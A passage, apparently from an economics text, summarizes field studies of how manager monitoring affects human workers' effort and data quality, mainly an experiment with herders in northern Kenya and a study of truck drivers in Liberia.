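A field experiment in northern Kenya found no sign of crowding out. Jensen and colleagues studied 113 herders who photographed and classified grazing land through a phone app over 149 days in 2015. The project paid the herders for each submission, up to ten a day. Managers could easily count submissions but had difficulty judging their quality. Every five days, managers called each herder in one group to report how much of their recent data was of poor quality. A second group received calls that did not mention quality, and a third received no calls.

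The calls about quality improved it, even in ways the manager had not mentioned, and improved it significantly more than the other calls did. The number of submissions did not change. Pay and the conditions for dismissal also stayed the same, so the calls did not increase the formal penalty for careless work. Workers might still have feared for their jobs, but the researchers attribute the improvement to greater job satisfaction. Workers who live far from their employer may take a manager's attention as a sign that the work matters, while those who see several supervisors a day, as at the Chinese car factory, need that sign less.

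Jensen and colleagues also cite de Rochambeau's study of truck drivers in Liberia, in which closer monitoring worsened the performance of drivers who had previously done well. This finding, along with the evidence that some fundraising callers stayed honest when detection seemed unlikely, suggests that an employer has least to gain from monitoring her best workers. If she can identify them from past performance, she can leave them alone and monitor the others more closely.
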